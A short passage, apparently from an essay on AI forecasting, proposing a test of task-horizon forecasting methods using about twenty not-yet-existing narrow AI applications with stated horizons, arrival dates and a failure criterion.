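One technology is not enough to test the method. Forecasters could pick about twenty narrower technologies that don't exist yet, such as AI that runs a company's payroll or handles a drug trial's paperwork without help. For each, they would state the horizon they think it requires and the date they expect it to arrive, and other people would forecast the same dates without using task trends. If AI reached the stated horizon but the technology didn't arrive in the time allowed, that would count as a failure, even if the forecaster could later explain why the threshold should have been higher.
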